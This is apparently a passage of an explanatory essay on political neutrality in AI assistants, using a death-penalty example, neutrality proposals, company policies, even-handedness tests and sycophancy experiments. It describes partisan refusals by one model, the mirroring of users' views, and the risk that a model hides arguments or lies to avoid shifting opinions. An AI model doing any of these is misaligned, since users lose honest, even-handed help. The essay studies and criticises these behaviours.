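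An even-handed answer still isn't strictly neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why no answer could be. Treating both sides with respect already affirms values such as tolerance. A compromise, such as keeping the death penalty only for terrorism, is a position with its own opponents. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger, so in Texas it would help those who want executions to continue. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because a company's intentions are hard to discern and the effects of its answers are uncertain. Training is another obstacle, because developers use text and ratings from people with opinions, and a model that is balanced on average can still lean in a particular answer.

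Fisher and colleagues think companies should still try to approximate neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to single answers. For example, an assistant can refuse to answer, present all the reasonable views, or label a slanted answer as slanted. Others apply to an assistant's behaviour across many conversations, and one relies on a market of assistants with different slants.

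Two of their proposals pull in opposite directions. Under "uniform neutrality", an assistant answers alike whatever it knows about the user. They write this as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the model, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of information about the person asking. Under "reflective neutrality", the assistant adopts each user's own bias. That is mirroring, and the argument for it is that the company no longer imposes one slant on everybody. The name comes from a technique in which therapists stay neutral by repeating a patient's thoughts back to them. The analogy is weak, because a therapist who says "you feel that murderers deserve to die" hasn't agreed or supplied any evidence.

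Giving every user the same answer isn't enough, since a model that told everyone to keep the death penalty would satisfy the formula. An even-handed answer must also present the reasonable views, and somebody has to decide which those are. An assistant can also be too balanced. When Fisher and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers about rights from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was right. GPT-4o came closest to the behaviour they wanted, although it also did the grading.

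### An answer both sides would call fair

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes using surveys to determine what counts as neutral. On a controversial question, the assistant should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. People can approve of an answer in this sense without agreeing with it. Stray calls this standard "maximum equal approval" and sees it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

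Suppose a company surveys supporters and opponents of the death penalty about three possible answers, with these invented results:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 65% | 60% |

Answer A is clearly slanted. Requiring equal percentages of approval from both sides favours B, although more people on both sides approve of C. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which would favour C. That version seems better, because choosing B would leave both sides less satisfied just to avoid a five-point gap between them.

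Stray rejects the simpler rule that an assistant should never change anyone's mind. A company could train a model to follow that rule by penalizing any shift in users' voting intentions, but the model might then hide good arguments or lie to keep those intentions from changing. If the nurse changes her mind after a fair account of both sides, nothing has gone wrong.

The definition can favor a vague answer over an accurate one when one side has its facts wrong. Many supporters of the death penalty may believe that it saves money. Because they would rate only fair representation, they could approve of an answer that explains why life imprisonment looks expensive and then reports that executions usually cost more. Stray expects the winning answer to be rigorous if people value accuracy, but some people will mark down any answer that corrects them. If the correction cuts supporters' approval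 from 60% to 45%, a vaguer answer that calls the costs "disputed" could win. Stray's evidence makes this plausible. He cites research showing that partisans see even careful news reports as biased, and he thinks approval on the most heated questions might reach only 20% on each side.

His example of a factual error is the flat earth. He sees no need for an assistant to hedge constantly about the earth's shape, but if a user believes it is flat, he would have the assistant include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth prove more convincing. The answer then depends on the user's beliefs, which is close to mirroring. This is defensible if the assistant includes the flat-earth arguments in order to answer them, as a good teacher would, and reaches the same conclusion it gives everyone else.

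A safer rule would be to rely on evidence for well-established facts and use surveys only to decide how to present the disagreement that remains. Somebody would still have to decide which groups count as sides. Stray thinks surveys could handle perhaps three to five groups, and he warns that an attacker could make a fringe position look more popular than it is.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

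In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for something close to the even-handed answer. By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should generally not volunteer political opinions. Szczesny, a blogger, quotes a passage that calls for "professional reticence" about Claude's own opinions. Companies that build products on Claude can turn off the default balance, for example to offer debate practice.

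The constitution also gives a rough test for manipulation that applies well to silent tailoring. Influencing someone is a red flag if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is doing so, or expects the person would be upset to find out. The nurse might well be upset to learn that an answer left out wrongful convictions because of her profile.

OpenAI has a similar default in its Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI says models should avoid steering users with an agenda. In an early 2025 version, according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an objective point of view was a "user-level" rule, which users could override. Under the Spec, the assistant may acknowledge why a user holds a view, but it shouldn't change its own stance solely to agree with them.

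The companies' tests only partly match these rules. Anthropic gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and checks whether it treats them alike. Ronil, writing for KnowTechie, reports scores of 94% and 95% for two 2025 Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

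By October, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99% for three of its newest models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an audit from a machine-run site, checked five Anthropic pages and found that none gave the number of test pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that score. The site then ran its own test of 36 pairs, and two judge models from other companies rated Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the true rates could be as low as 82%. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, declined to write an email for a Republican seven times out of ten and declined the Democratic version once in ten.

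A model can score well on a test like this and still mirror its users. It could tell the nurse that the death penalty should be kept and her brother that it should be abolished, and it would have treated them alike if both answers were equally warm and equally long.

OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring mirroring. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with various political slants, and scores the answers for five kinds of bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that one of these is amplifying a user's emotional political language, and criticizes the company for never defining "bias". But slanted wording is only one cue to a user's politics. To detect answers tailored to what an assistant remembers about a user, testers have to ask the same neutral question from accounts with different histories, as Princeton's researchers did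 with ChatGPT.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

The US government has its own definition of neutrality. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and act as neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

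In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The order doesn't govern what companies sell to the public, and a later president could withdraw it without Congress. It may still influence consumer products, because companies often sell the same models to the government and the public. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicized its work on even-handedness as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

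The order illustrates why neutrality is hard to define. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma and gives no right-wing example. Its defenders can reply that it responds to slants companies had built in, such as the one in Google's image generator, which in 2024 changed the race of historical figures. Either way, the order targets a model's default slant. A model that agreed with the nurse because she had stated her view could arguably comply, since she would have prompted the judgment.

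### Which adaptations to allow

Banning all personalization would prevent a lot of mirroring, but it would also remove features people reasonably want. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of personalization: adapting to a user's preferred style, such as length or formality, using knowledge about the user, and adopting the user's values or ideology. They also argue that a model without personalization isn't neutral, because developers have already fitted it to the people who rated its answers. In one project they cite, roughly 20 workers supplied 80% of the ratings.

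Kirk and colleagues propose that governments or international bodies set limits that nobody can lift, that companies add limits of their own, and that users adjust whatever remains. They leave much of what belongs at each level open to debate.

The assistant can adapt its style to the nurse, and use most of what it knows about her, without special permission. For example, it can look up her state's law and, because of her job, describe lethal injection in clinical terms. A useful check is whether an opponent of the death penalty with the same job in the same state would get an answer with the same substance.

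Values need more care. If a user states a value in her question, the assistant can openly reason from it. If the value comes from memory, the assistant should say so in the answer, for example by noting that it started from her earlier remark about retribution, and she should be able to delete that remark. The assistant shouldn't guess her values from her age or occupation, a kind of profiling that Kirk and colleagues list among the risks of personalization.

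An assistant should adopt a general slant only if the user turns it on, preferably for one task at a time. The slant could determine which values an answer starts from, but it shouldn't change what the assistant reports about costs or deterrence. If the user sincerely asks about abolishing the death penalty, the assistant should mention wrongful convictions whatever her settings are. That limits her control a little, but she can still ask for a one-sided case.

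### The price in approval

A company that did all this might lose some goodwill. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* describes an experiment in which 200 people discussed three policies, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, the "objective" one put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. In separate tests, a user repeatedly pressed the model to change its answers to factual questions. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. But the 200 participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

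These ratings are less discouraging than they look. Users rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. The accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, so nobody knows how accurate each version was about the four-day week. The objective version had instructions to point out problems in people's reasoning and to disagree when appropriate, which is closer to challenging the nurse than to giving her both sides. The experiment didn't include an even-handed answer in a friendly tone, which might have done better.

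People changed their opinions about equally often with each version. Those who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. Some loss of confidence is probably healthy for someone who has heard only one side, though a company that judged its assistant by satisfaction alone might count it as a failure.

Honest feedback didn't produce better work either, at least on simple tasks. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them with the assistant's feedback. The final emails didn't differ significantly in quality between versions of the assistant, so companies can't count on users noticing the benefits of a more accurate assistant in everyday use.

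### When there is no middle ground

A balanced summary may achieve very little on some subjects. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses conflicts, such as the one over abortion, in which people's positions are part of their identity and each side has coherent values that the other rejects. Many people avoid speaking openly about these subjects because it can damage their reputation and friendships.

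Some critics think existing tools are designed for the wrong goal. Researchers who build chatbots to reduce polarization may count it a success when someone's view moves from 7 to 4 on a scale, but that person may just be tired or deferring to the machine. Artificial moral advisers help people reason more carefully from their own principles but don't expose them to other people's.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues' prototype, CONSIDER, has the user engage with an opposing opinion written by a language model. It aims to help users clarify their own values, even if the two sides move no closer. The justification comes from Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be right, may contain part of the truth, or may help people understand their own side. The opinion has to be serious enough to challenge users without being so hostile that they give up. The paper sets out a design and its risks, so whether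 CONSIDER helps people is still unknown.

The nurse would have to choose to use a tool like this, because if it were the default, the assistant would be arguing with everyone. Using it before talking to her brother might prepare her better than a list of pros and cons, since she would practise answering objections. But that depends on the model making the argument her brother would make. If he opposes executions for religious reasons and the model argues only about wrongful convictions, she won't have practised answering his argument.
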